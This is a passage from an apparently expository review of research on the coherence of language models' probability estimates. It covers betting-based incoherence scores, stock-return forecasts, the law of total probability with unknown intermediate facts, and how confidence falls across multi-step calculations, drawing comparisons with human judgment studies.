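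In the kitchen example, the best strategy is to sell a quarter of a ticket on each of the four dates. The bettor collects 4 × 0.25 × 30 = 30 cents, pays out 25 cents and keeps 5 cents, so the score is 0.05.

The score is also the distance from the model's answers to the nearest coherent forecast, meaning the smallest d for which some coherent forecast lies within d of every answer. Here, the nearest coherent forecast gives each finishing date 25%, which moves every answer by 5 percentage points, or 0.05. To see why the guaranteed profit can't exceed d, suppose a coherent forecast q differs from each of the model's answers by at most d. The bettor's average profit over the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities in q, is Σᵢ bᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ). This average is at most d because the stakes total at most 1, and a guaranteed profit can't be larger than the average. Andrews and Sarkar use the minimax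 theorem to show that the best bets reach d exactly.

One particularly incoherent case involves a stock's next-day return, measured in standard deviations. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. Any two of these answers are coherent together, since the wide range is likelier than either narrow one and the probabilities of the narrow ranges sum to less than 1. But all three together are incoherent, because the probabilities of the narrow ranges should sum to 0.8167 and they sum to 0.7833.

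The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range, for 0.2611 in total, and sells a third of a ticket on the wide range for 0.2722. If the return lands in the wide range, it also lands in one of the narrow ones, so the bettor collects a third and pays out a third. If it lands anywhere else, all the tickets are worthless. Either way, the bettor keeps the difference of 0.0111. The nearest coherent forecast moves each of the three answers by the same amount, to 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056, so that the first two sum to the third, apart from rounding.

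The distance that the profit measures depends on how the stakes are limited. If the total stake is capped, the profit measures the largest change that any single answer needs. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) caps each bet separately, so the profit measures a weighted average of the changes. Profits from different studies may therefore not be comparable. Kato also warns against reading such distances as calibration errors. In one example, a forecaster's answers to a question and its negation are on average 3/16 away from coherence, but this proves an average calibration error of only 1/16.

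The score is not very sensitive for rare events. Suppose a model puts the chance of a gas leak at 1% in one conversation and the chance of no leak at 99.9% in another. The implied risks differ tenfold, yet the score is just 0.0045. The profit measure that Paleka and colleagues used suits risk estimates better because it penalises such errors more heavily.

### Fourteen questions about tomorrow's return

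In their main test, Andrews and Sarkar showed each model an unnamed stock's last 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, and defined four ranges for the next day's return: below −1, −1 to 0, 0 to 1, and 1 or above. These ranges combine into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain. In a separate conversation for each event, the model gave a probability to four decimal places. The sample was 100 stock-days, two stocks on each of 50 dates between August and December 2025.

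The researchers tested 15 models and collected 365,100 answers, about 95% from GPT-OSS-120B. OpenAI had released this open model before the first of the dates, so its training data couldn't have included the outcomes. The model had also looked unusually coherent in early trials.

It was the most coherent of the 15 models, with an average score of 0.0021. It scored at least 0.01 on 6 of the 100 stock-days, whereas rounding to four decimals could produce at most 0.00005. The least coherent model, Mistral Small 3.2, averaged 0.1994, almost a hundred times as much. On a typical stock-day, any coherent forecast would differ from at least one of Mistral's answers by about 20 points or more.

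Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores from 0.1966 to 0.2157. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.91). Forecasts can differ in quality and still get similar Brier scores, partly because next-day returns are nearly unpredictable. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who knew only how often they fell in each range would score about 0.205, and it would be hard to do much better. The Brier score also squares errors, so an answer 3 percentage points from the best available probability adds just 0.0009 to the expected score. Coherence is easier to measure here because luck in the market doesn't affect it. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 could be clearly separated by coherence and only 32 by accuracy.

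For one-day returns two, five and ten years ahead, GPT-OSS-120B's average scores were between 0.0070 and 0.0080, three to four times its next-day score.

### Linking stocks and days

Forecasts about two stocks can conflict in more ways. When Andrews and Sarkar added 16 questions about pairs of returns, such as whether both stocks would fall below −1, GPT-OSS-120B's average score rose by 0.0024, more than its entire score on the basic questions. Questions linking several days (up to four, with 256 possible combinations of ranges) also raised the score.

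Adding questions can never lower the score, so the researchers also compared sets of equal size. Each set had eight questions, four about a single stock or day and four about combinations. In the linked sets, the combinations divided at least one event into all its possible cases. For example, the chances that stock A falls below −1 while stock B lands in each of its four ranges must add up to the chance that A falls below −1. In the dispersed sets, the combinations belonged to different events, so no such sum applied. The linked sets scored higher by 0.0010 for pairs of stocks and 0.0021 for pairs of days.

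This doesn't necessarily mean that models answer linked questions worse. Any small error violates an equation, but the dispersed sets mostly impose looser limits, which allow some error. A model's answers to twenty questions about a building project are more likely to contradict one another when the questions are closely related, even if each answer is just as good.

### Remarks that should not matter

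Andrews and Sarkar then tested GPT-OSS-120B on the same 14 basic questions, changing only the text around them. In one experiment they added a short note in which the user mentioned having had coffee that morning, having a phone battery at 70%, being scared about the stock, or having put 10% of their savings into it. Each of these notes made the forecasts less coherent. Incoherence rose most when the user wrote "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" or admitted to knowing little about forecasting but having a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Irrelevant details could raise the incoherence score about tenfold.

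A slight pull towards the number in the note would be enough to do this. Suppose that mentioning 70% moves every answer 5% of the way towards 70%. The probabilities for the four ranges should sum to 1, but they would sum to 0.95 + 4 × 0.05 × 0.70 = 1.09. A bettor who sells a quarter of a ticket on each range would gain 0.0225, more than ten times the model's usual score. No single answer would look odd. For example, a probability of 16% would become 18.7%.

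Even if the optimistic note was a reason to expect a gain, the model should have lowered the chance of a loss by as much as it raised the chance of a gain, which would have kept its answers coherent.

Dragonevskiy argues that learning to predict text can itself produce such effects. Suppose half the authors in the training data assert a claim and half deny it, but those who assert it wrote 60% of the chatty texts and only 40% of the formal ones. A perfect predictor of text would give the claim 60% after a chatty prompt and 40% after a formal one. Both are correct predictions of what such an author would write, but a user's style has no bearing on whether the claim is true, so at least one is a bad answer to the user's question. More data of the same kind would not remove the difference. However, the argument covers only the text-prediction stage, and chatbots go through further training that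 may weaken the effect.

Relevant information didn't always make GPT-OSS-120B more coherent either. Naming the company raised the model's incoherence score a little, and adding a news headline about the company raised it a lot. Listing how many of the 60 past returns fell in each range lowered the score. But the score rose sharply when the model was told to count the returns itself, start from the proportions and then apply its judgment. Without code to do the counting, the model may have miscounted differently in different conversations. Averaging five answers to each question helped only slightly, because the model nearly always gave the same answer.

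All these variations used one kind of question and one model. The results show that trivial changes can matter, but not how much they would affect other models or answers to questions about building costs. Andrews and Sarkar also caution that the 15 models might rank differently if the questions were asked in another way.

### Asking everything at once

When the prompt listed all 14 events together, in random order, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence score fell to about the level that rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its complement together also lowered the score, but asking about pairs of more loosely related events raised it.

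Filbry and colleagues saw a similar improvement on 30 sets of related questions about future events, such as a film's rating on a review site. When they asked the questions in separate conversations, more than half of the sets were incoherent for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked them in a single conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma-4-31B, a smaller open model. They conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability, and that answers from separate conversations conflict because the models have no lasting representation to draw on.

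More recent models also benefit from being asked for related estimates together. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) wrote character sketches in the style of the Linda problem. One describes Tomasz, a keen birdwatcher, and asks how likely he is to drive a long-haul truck and belong to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated such conjunctions 2 to 3 points higher, relative to their less likely part, when the questions were asked in separate conversations rather than in one. This difference doesn't necessarily amount to a fallacy, because even in separate conversations Claude Sonnet 5.5 on average gave the conjunction a lower probability than its less likely part.

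These results suggest that the problem is more habit than ability. All 14 stock events are combinations of four ranges, so a model only has to estimate four probabilities and add them up. GPT-OSS-120B evidently does something like this when it sees the events side by side, but not when it sees just one. It could make its separate answers agree without remembering other conversations if it always began by estimating the same four ranges from the same 60 returns, because it tends to repeat itself. But the counting instructions asked for much the same thing and backfired, so a prompt may not be enough to create the habit. Andrews and Sarkar suggest training models to reason through related events.

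The joint answers show only that the model can make its numbers add up, which it could also do with bad estimates of the four ranges. Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, found that joint answers can be worse in some ways. They gave older models, including GPT-4o, a few points on a hidden curve and asked for its values elsewhere, without written reasoning. When a model gave all the values in one reply, they were more consistent with each other but matched the given points less closely. Warning the models that the points did not determine the curve widened the spread of the separate answers, as it should, but had much less effect on the joint ones.

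Few people will ask all their questions at once. Matta and colleagues argue that a model's answers should be coherent even across separate conversations, because the questions are still about the same world. Andrews adds a reasonable exception for role-play, where a model told to answer as a cautious surveyor in one conversation and a cheerful builder in another need not give matching probabilities.

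### Five estimates instead of one

Averaging several estimates from the same person can improve accuracy, so asking a model for several estimates in one reply might also help. Jhang compared asking for a single number with asking for five estimates and a weight for each, then taking the weighted average. The tasks covered several classic errors of human judgment, and Jhang fixed the plan before the main data collection.

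The effects varied by model and task. Only one of 45 planned tests showed an effect clearly above the minimum Jhang had set in advance as large enough to matter, and in that test, using five estimates instead of one made the answers less accurate. The model had to give the probability of an outcome after being told that it had occurred. The answer should have been close to 100%, but GPT-OSS-120B fell short by about 10 percentage points more with five estimates than with one. One likely reason is that no estimate can exceed 100%, so any spread among the five pulls their average down. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell short by about 4 points less with five estimates.

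Results for irrelevant numbers were similarly mixed. Jhang put a high or low random number before a question and measured how closely the estimates followed it, on a logarithmic scale where 0 means not at all and 1 means completely. Using five estimates reduced the effect from 0.95 to 0.34 for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, but raised it from 0.04 to 0.20 for GPT-OSS-120B.

A follow-up experiment measured the effect of asking for weights separately from the effect of using them. Asking for weights raised three measures of error by 2 to 4 percentage points. Using a weighted average of the same five estimates instead of a plain one changed those measures by less than 0.1 points. The request had changed the estimates themselves, so no other averaging method would have removed the added error.

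### Scales, labels and choices

Even the range of the rating scale can affect how informative a model's confidence ratings are. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) had models answer test questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each of the six main models used only three values for at least 78% of its ratings. GPT-5.2 chose 95 most often, but only 85% of the answers it rated 95 were right. On a scale from 0 to 20, every model's ratings separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better.

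A preference for round numbers would also limit coherence. A model that answers only in multiples of 5 can't assign a probability of one third to each of three equally likely outcomes. If it gives each 35%, it scores 0.017, eight times GPT-OSS-120B's average on the stock questions. So some incoherence in everyday answers may come from rounding alone. Asking for four decimals, as Andrews and Sarkar did, makes this less likely.

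A model's stated confidence may also conflict with its decisions. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) measured the confidence of five small, older Qwen2.5 models in three ways: as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five verbal labels, and as a decision to answer or pass. The correlations between these measures ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. A right answer scored 1 point, a wrong answer lost 2, and a pass scored 0, so answering had a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right was above two-thirds. Yet the models passed 27% of the time when they stated a confidence of at least 90%.

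In Dragonevskiy's tests of small models, answers in a single format were mostly close to coherent. But bets that combined answers from different formats, or answers about a statement and its negation, could guarantee a profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked.

Even Jev, the model built to return probabilities, gives different answers in different formats. Li and colleagues found that its probability for the same label differed by 0.09 on average between a yes-or-no question and a multiple-choice one. According to Kato, an earlier version of Jev's documentation included a question for which Jev gave 0.22 when asked for one probability, but 0.01 for "yes" when asked to choose between yes and no. The multiple-choice format forces Jev's probabilities to sum to 1, so a tester who used only that format would find no incoherence. But a program that compared a multiple-choice probability with a threshold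 chosen for yes-or-no answers could still make the wrong decision.

Smaller changes in wording can matter too. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models' stated confidence varied more when researchers reworded the request for confidence than when they reworded the request for the answer. If two related forecasts disagree, the tester therefore needs to ask each question in several ways to tell whether the inconsistency persists or comes from a particular phrase.

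## Testing reasoning through an unknown intermediate fact

Some probabilities depend on a fact that nobody in the conversation knows, which statisticians call a latent state. Suppose a surveyor reports that a wall can be removed without adding a steel beam. How much the homeowner should trust the report depends on whether the surveyor is careful, which the homeowner can only judge from the surveyor's past work.

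Say the surveyor is careful with probability 0.7, and the claim about the wall is true with probability 0.9 if the surveyor is careful and 0.5 if not. The right answer weights each case by its probability: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. This is the law of total probability, the same rule that combined owners' and renters' support for a tram line. In general,

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z)

where X is the event in question, z runs over the possible states of the unknown fact, and P(X | z) is the probability of X if z is the true state.

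The homeowner has a 22% chance of having to pay for a beam. An easy mistake is to assume the surveyor is careful, because that is probable, and answer 0.9, which would lead the homeowner to expect only a 10% chance.

Potash measures such gaps in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). On this scale, going from 1% to 2% is about as large a change as going from 33% to 50%. The log-odds of 0.9 are 2.20 and those of 0.78 are 1.27, so the shortcut leaves a residual of 0.93.

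### Treating the best guess as fact

Psychologists were studying this shortcut by the early 1970s. *The best guess hypothesis in multistage inference* (Gettys, Kelly and Peterson, 1973) examined the idea that people who reason in stages carry only the most likely conclusion of one stage into the next. *The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference* (Johnson, 1974) describes a milder form, in which people first judge a report as if it were true and then adjust their answer to allow for an unreliable source.

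Johnson tested 22 American soldiers who had recently trained as image interpreters. One urn held mostly red balls and another held mostly blue. Each soldier had to say which urn a sample of balls had come from and give odds. An agent reported the colours of the sampled balls, which the soldiers never saw. The soldiers knew that the agent told the truth between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the problem.

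An unreliable agent's report is weaker evidence than most people would guess. If one urn has 90 red balls out of 100 and the other has 10, drawing a red ball makes the mostly red urn 9 times as likely as the other. If instead an agent who is right 70% of the time reports a red ball, the chance of that report is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66 from the mostly red urn and 0.34 from the other, so the odds are only about 1.9 to 1.

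Of the 21 soldiers whose answers Johnson analysed, 20 said they had allowed for the agent's reliability by multiplying their odds by it. In this example, that gives 9 × 0.7 = 6.3 to 1, more than three times the correct odds. The soldiers' odds were usually too low, because they underrated the evidence from several balls. But as the agents became less reliable, the correct odds fell much faster than the soldiers' odds, and with the least reliable agent theirs were generally too high.

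In *Multistage Inference Models for Intelligence Analysis*, Johnson and Halpin (1974) describe another experiment, in which 18 enlisted men judged what type of division they were facing. Some problems gave evidence about the division itself. Others gave evidence about a battalion or a company, which left one or two uncertain steps between the evidence and the division. The men's estimates became more extreme relative to the correct ones as the number of steps increased.

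A more recent paper, *Reasoning with uncertain categories* by Murphy, Chen and Ross, shows how persistent the shortcut can be. People saw coloured shapes (printed as patterns in the paper) that different children had supposedly drawn. In one display, Federico had drawn four striped squares and three black ones, and Cyrus had drawn four black squares. When asked about a new square, most people realised that Federico had probably drawn it but might not have. Black is the better prediction because 7 of the 11 squares are black, although striped would be more likely if Federico had certainly drawn the new one.

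People had just put the chance that they had named the right child at about 70%, but only 34% of their predictions took both children into account. This share rose to 69% when people instead had to write down a probability for every child before predicting. Telling them the probabilities didn't help. In another experiment, Murphy and colleagues had people choose among written explanations, and they chose the one that considered only the most likely child more often than the one that combined both children (45% against 35%).

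People do better when asked for every number in the formula. Murphy and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Zhao and Osherson that asked for the chance that a man would buy a car, the chance that he would if he won the lottery, and the chance that he would if he didn't. The answers roughly followed the law of total probability, perhaps because people coordinated their estimates when giving them all together.

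### Asking for each part separately

Potash asked for every number in a fresh conversation, so the models could not adjust one answer to fit another. The study was designed with the Scientist AI proposal for a purely predictive system in mind. A question with two possible states takes five calls: one for the event, one for each state, and one for the event given each state. For the last kind, the model is told to suppose that a completely reliable check has revealed the state. A positive residual means the direct answer for the event was higher than the one calculated from the other answers.

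The questions came in four families:

- **Sources.** News sources with known track records disagree about an event, such as whether a textile plant will close. The unknown fact is whether a particular source is careful.
- **Fault diagnosis.** An inspection log describes a faulty machine, such as a pump. The unknown fact is which of three faults it has, and the question is whether it will fail within 30 days.
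- **Causes.** A table records, for example, how many batteries from two production lines kept their capacity after slow or fast charging. The question is how likely a random battery is to keep its capacity if someone slow-charges it.
- **Linked claims.** These come from HoVer, an existing set of claims that combine several facts. A language model split the claims into parts and replaced the names with invented ones, so that models couldn't answer from memory. Sources of varying reliability report on each part.

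In one of the source questions, the records imply a probability of 0.258 that a newspaper is careful. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the right answer is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Someone who assumed the newspaper was careless would answer 0.374, a residual of 0.30.

The battery questions require correcting for a confounder, the production line. In one table, 59.8% of slow-charged batteries kept their capacity, but most of the batteries that technicians slow-charged came from the better line. The correct answer is 52.6%, found by weighting each line's success rate under slow charging by that line's share of all the batteries.

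The source, diagnosis and linked-claim questions also had a verbal version, which replaced the numbers with phrases such as "usually" or "almost always". The models then had to form their own probabilities, as they would for a real surveyor.

All seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts, which covered 95 items. Five items were about causes. The other 90 gave 130 tests of the law, because each linked claim contained two unknown facts.

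### Separating noise from persistent incoherence

A model can have a large residual because its answers vary or because its judgments conflict. To tell these apart, Potash asked 60 of the items in three wordings, beginning "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that".

Suppose one model's residuals for the three wordings of a question are 0.6, −0.4 and −0.2, and another's are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Both have an average size of 0.4. But the first model's residuals average to zero, while the second model's direct answer is too high for its parts in every wording. The calculation has four steps:

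1. Measure the variance of the residuals across wordings. It is 0.28 for the first model and 0.01 for the second. The average over all questions is σ², and its square root σ is the rewording noise.
2. Average the three residuals for each question and square the result. This gives 0 for the first model and 0.16 for the second.
3. Subtract σ²/3, because an average of three noisy numbers still contains a third of their variance. The second model has 0.157 left. The first model falls below zero, which counts as zero.
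4. Take the square root. The persistent residual is 0 for the first model and 0.40 for the second.

Potash averaged over 83 tests before doing the subtraction, because a single question would give a very rough estimate. The models answered each wording only once, so the noise also includes any variation there would have been between repeated answers to the same wording.

For most of the models, nearly all of the persistent residual varied from question to question, so no single correction would remove it. If a model's direct answers were instead always too high by the same amount, a user could subtract that amount.

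### Results for seven models

| Model | Mean residual | Same gap in percentage points | Rewording noise | Persistent residual (95% interval) | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 16,900 |
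| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 1,100 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent, and the difference between them could be due to chance. Four models had a persistent residual clearly above zero, though GPT-6.1 Sol's was small. DeepSeek V4-Pro was nearly exact on most questions but consistently wrong on a few. Its persistent residual was larger than its mean residual because the persistent measure gives extra weight to large errors.

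GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same mean residual, but a larger share of Gemini's persisted across wordings. The intervals overlap a good deal, so this difference may not be real. If it is, averaging several answers would help GLM users more than Gemini users.

When the question gave every number, all seven models had mean residuals below 0.06 on the source and diagnosis questions. Linked claims were harder, with mean residuals from 0.01 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.38 for Claude Haiku 5.5 when every number was given, and from 0.16 to 0.80 in the verbal version. Vague wording alone doesn't explain the larger residuals in the verbal version, because six of the seven models stayed at or below 0.11 on the verbal diagnosis questions. The models seem to have most trouble when they have to both form their own numbers and follow a link from one claim to another.

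The models made almost no mistakes on the questions about causes. DeepSeek and GLM each made one clear mistake, on the same table. Both gave the success rate among the batteries that had received the treatment, as if technicians had chosen those batteries at random. Both had answered every component question correctly, so they had all the numbers they needed.

Longer reasoning was not associated with greater coherence. The two most coherent models reasoned least, but models from different companies differ in many other ways, so Potash also compared the three wordings of the same question within each model. The amount of reasoning a wording prompted had little correlation with the coherence of the answers (between −0.08 and 0.13). These results are compatible with the large gains that Filbry and colleagues saw when models could write out their reasoning instead of answering immediately, because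 every model Potash tested reasoned to some extent and Potash didn't change their effort settings.

The estimates of persistent incoherence come from just 57 items, which limits what they can show. Potash also left out questions where the event or any state had a probability below 10% or above 90%, so the results provide little evidence about rare risks. The prompts offered no tools, and a model that could run code might do better on the arithmetic.

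The prompts also contained all the evidence, whereas a model asked about a kitchen has to rely partly on general knowledge. In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) tested how well GPT-4o and other models that are now old could estimate probabilities from such knowledge. They took 80 published networks of linked events, from fields such as health and finance, and asked the models for the probability of each event given the events that influence it. The models' answers were closer to the published figures than random or equal probabilities were. The study was about these individual probabilities, so it did not check whether combining them would give the same answer as asking a model directly.

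### Do larger residuals mark worse answers?

Within each model, the size of the residual and the direct answer's error had a rank correlation of 0.40 to 0.62. When the residual was above 0.5, the direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when the residual was 0.1 or less. However, only two tests for GPT-6.1 Sol and four for Claude Opus 5.5 had residuals above 0.5.

Arithmetic guarantees some of this link, as it did for the two kitchen totals that were $12,000 apart. If the errors in the direct and assembled answers were independent, normally distributed and equally large on average, and all questions were equally hard, arithmetic alone would still produce a rank correlation of about 0.37 between the residual and the direct answer's error.

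In the real data, arithmetic probably accounts for less of the link, because the two answers share much of their error. Even where the answers agreed to within 0.1, the direct answer was off by 0.21 to 0.41 on average, or roughly 5 to 10 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. So arithmetic doesn't explain the whole link.

Some of the rest probably comes from mixing easy questions with hard ones. Averaged over the models, the direct answer's error was 0.09 when the question gave every number and 0.69 when it used words, and residuals were generally larger on the verbal questions too. Some of the error on verbal questions doesn't reflect bad reasoning, because Potash computed the true answers from hidden numbers. A model that took "usually" to mean 80% could lose accuracy if the hidden number was 70%.

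A large residual is still a good reason to distrust an answer, but the correlations may overstate how well residuals would identify the worst answers among equally difficult questions.

### Is it the human error?

We can't answer this directly from residuals, because they show only that two routes give different answers. A model that simply assumed the surveyor was careful would have a residual of 0.93. So would a model that correctly put the chance that the wall can be removed without a beam at 78%, but whose answers to the component questions combined to about 58%.

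Results on the linked claims do show that the most coherent models don't routinely make the error of treating the likelier state as fact. One claim about an invented publisher is true only if the publisher publishes a certain author. That link has a probability of 0.487, and the whole claim has a probability of 0.458. A model that made the error would treat the link as false and give the claim a probability of zero. For questions of this kind, the error would leave a residual of at least 2.4 when the link is probably false and at least 0.1 when it is probably true. Half of the tests on linked claims were about such links, yet GPT-6.1 Sol's mean residual on the fully specified ones was 0.012.

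Less coherent models could sometimes be making the error. Claude Haiku 5.5 had residuals above 0.5 in 32 of the 130 tests, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had them in 25.

The direction of the residuals suggests that the models aren't all making the same error. Treating the best guess as fact raises the answer when the likelier state favours the event and lowers it otherwise, so the sign of the average residual depends on the questions. All the models answered the same questions, so if they shared this error, their average residuals should have the same sign. Direct answers were higher than assembled ones by an average of 0.14 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.08 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, but lower by 0.11 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. On the verbal linked claims, direct answers averaged 0.19 higher for DeepSeek and 0.32 lower for Gemini.

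A model that treats its best guess about the intermediate fact as certain can get all the components right and still give a bad direct answer. Gemini fits this pattern best. Where its residual was above 0.5, its direct answers had an average error of 1.68, compared with 1.25 for its assembled answers. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the assembled answers were less accurate than the direct ones, so much of their incoherence must come from the component judgments. DeepSeek's largest errors were in the probabilities of the states.

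### A test that would show the mechanism

Earlier experiments by Murphy and Ross suggest a better test. When they changed the features of the less likely category, people's predictions stayed the same, but when they changed the features of the likelier one, the predictions moved. A tester could make similar changes to the story about the surveyor and see which ones a model's direct answer responds to:

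| How the answer is formed | Original case | True with probability 0.1 if careless | Careful with probability 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of total probability | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Likelier state treated as fact | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Odds for a careful surveyor multiplied by the chance of care | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Both states weighted equally | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

In the original case, these rules give answers only a few points apart, a difference that noise from rewording could easily hide. The changes separate them much more clearly. A model that treats the likelier state as fact will ignore what happens if the surveyor is careless until carelessness becomes the likelier state, when its answer will change abruptly. A model that lowers its odds to allow for doubt about the surveyor, as Johnson's soldiers did, will also ignore the careless case, but its answer will fall gradually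 as the surveyor becomes less likely to be careful.

Current models would probably calculate the answer if the prompt gave these numbers, so the tester should describe the surveyor's record in words. In separate conversations, the tester would ask for the probability of each state and of the event given each state, then use those probabilities to calculate what each of the four rules predicts. The rule whose predictions best match the model's direct answers across many stories is the most likely mechanism. Johnson and Halpin compared rules in this way for the soldiers. The correct rule's odds had an average correlation of only 0.31 with the soldiers' odds. The correlation was 0.80 for a rule that multiplied each soldier's own odds for a perfectly reliable agent by the actual agent's reliability.

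The tester could also ask the model to write down the probability of every state before giving its direct answer, as Murphy and colleagues did with people. If the model had been leaving out the less likely state, this should bring its answer closer to the truth. The tester would have to judge the answer by its accuracy, since a model that has already written down the probabilities can easily give an answer that agrees with them.

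## Testing whether confidence falls as steps accumulate

Suppose a model calculates the price of a stone worktop in ten steps, such as converting the measurements and subtracting the hole for the sink, and each step has a 95% chance of being right. Its confidence in the whole calculation should usually be lower than its confidence in any one step. How much lower depends on whether mistakes tend to occur together.

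### How far confidence should fall

If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being right and the mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If we don't know how the mistakes are related, that chance could be anywhere from 50% to 95%.

All ten steps can be right only if each one is, so the chance that all are right can't exceed the chance that the least reliable step is right. This extends the rule for two events to any number of events.

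For the lower limit, consider the chance of at least one mistake. Adding up the ten separate chances gives 10 × 5% = 50%. This sum counts a calculation with two mistakes twice, so the true chance of at least one mistake is 50% or less, and the chance of none is at least 50%. In general, if pᵢ is the chance that step i is right,

max(0, 1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ)) ≤ P(all steps right) ≤ min pᵢ

| Steps, each 95% likely to be right | Lowest possible | Independent mistakes | Highest possible |
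|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 75% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 50% | 60% | 95% |
| 20 | 0% | 36% | 95% |

Confidence can stay at 95% only if the steps all go wrong together, for example because the only doubt is whether the drawing is in inches or centimetres. It falls to the lower limit if no calculation ever contains more than one mistake. Most calculations fall between these two cases. If there is a 3% chance of misreading the drawing, which would make every step wrong, and independent slips account for the rest of each step's 5% risk, the chance that all ten steps are right is 79%.

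The wording of the question also matters. If it defines 95% as the chance that a step is right when all earlier steps are right, multiplying gives 60% regardless of how the mistakes are related.

### People stay close to the single step

An event with a 90% chance of happening has only a 48% chance of happening seven times in a row, if the trials are independent. Someone who focuses on the 90% might still prefer betting on the run to betting on a coin toss. In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), Bar-Hillel tested this by asking people to choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of events. Their choices suggested that they overestimated the chance that every event in a series would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would. In both cases, their judgment was biased towards the probability of a single event.

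The same habit can make people too pessimistic. Someone with a 60% chance of winning each round of a game has about a 98% chance of being ahead after 101 rounds. In *Probability Judgements in Multi-Stage Problems*, Gneezy gave people the probabilities for one stage of a similar process and asked them about the long run. Their estimates were too low because they stayed close to the single-stage probabilities.

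Practice doesn't seem to stop people from overestimating the probability that several events will all happen. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) found in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* that more experience with the separate events made people's estimates track the true values better, but they were still too high. Memory aids showing the separate probabilities did reduce the overestimation. Nilsson and colleagues propose that people take a weighted average of the probabilities instead of multiplying them. The average of ten 95% probabilities is 95%, so someone who did this would be as sure of ten steps as of one.

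### Asking small models for both numbers

Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, asked four small open models to solve mathematics problems. After every step, the models rated their confidence both that the step, "taken on its own", was correct and, separately, that all the steps so far were correct. The problems were school-level word problems and mid-difficulty competition questions. Each model tried each problem eight times, for 15,200 attempts in total.

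Theron then kept the problems that a model solved between 15% and 85% of the time, and had Claude Opus 5.5 find the first wrong step in each solution without seeing the ratings. This left 2,017 solutions with an identified first error. In a blind check of 30 solutions, Theron agreed with Claude's choice in 28.

| Model | Confidence in the step, at the first error | Confidence in all steps so far, at the first error | Share of analysed solutions with an error |
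|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.3% | 95.1% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.6% | 97.2% | 53% |
| Mistral-7B | 99.3% | 99.2% | 64% |
| Phi-4 (14.7B) | 99.9% | 99.9% | 40% |

Confidence in the whole chain followed confidence in the current step almost exactly. It also barely changed at the first error. Llama's whole-chain rating fell by ten points or more at 8.7% of its errors, and the other models' ratings fell that much at no more than 1.6% of theirs.

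A model can coherently give 95% to each step and 95% to the whole chain, the highest rating the chain could then have, if all its doubt concerns something that affects every step. If each step rating instead means the chance that the step is right given that the earlier ones are right, the whole-chain rating should equal the product of the step ratings. Qwen's whole-chain rating was 9.2 points above that product on average. The excess was under two points for the other models, but only because they were nearly certain of every step, so multiplying hardly lowered the result. Even this comparison isn't a strict test, because a later step can confirm an earlier one, and a model may then reasonably become more confident in the chain.

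High confidence at an error doesn't prove overconfidence either, because a calibrated forecaster who says 95% is still wrong one time in 20, and each of those errors is made with high confidence. The evidence of overconfidence is that errors were far more common than the models estimated. Qwen estimated about a 5% chance of a mistake, but 42% of the solutions contained one. Mistral estimated about 1%, and 64% contained one.

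Theron chose problems that the models sometimes failed, which inflates these error rates but probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Even if every solution to the other problems had been flawless, errors would have appeared in 13% of all Qwen's correctly formatted solutions, 17% of Llama's and 28% of Mistral's. For the models to be calibrated overall, their confidence would have had to be far lower on the problems Theron left out.

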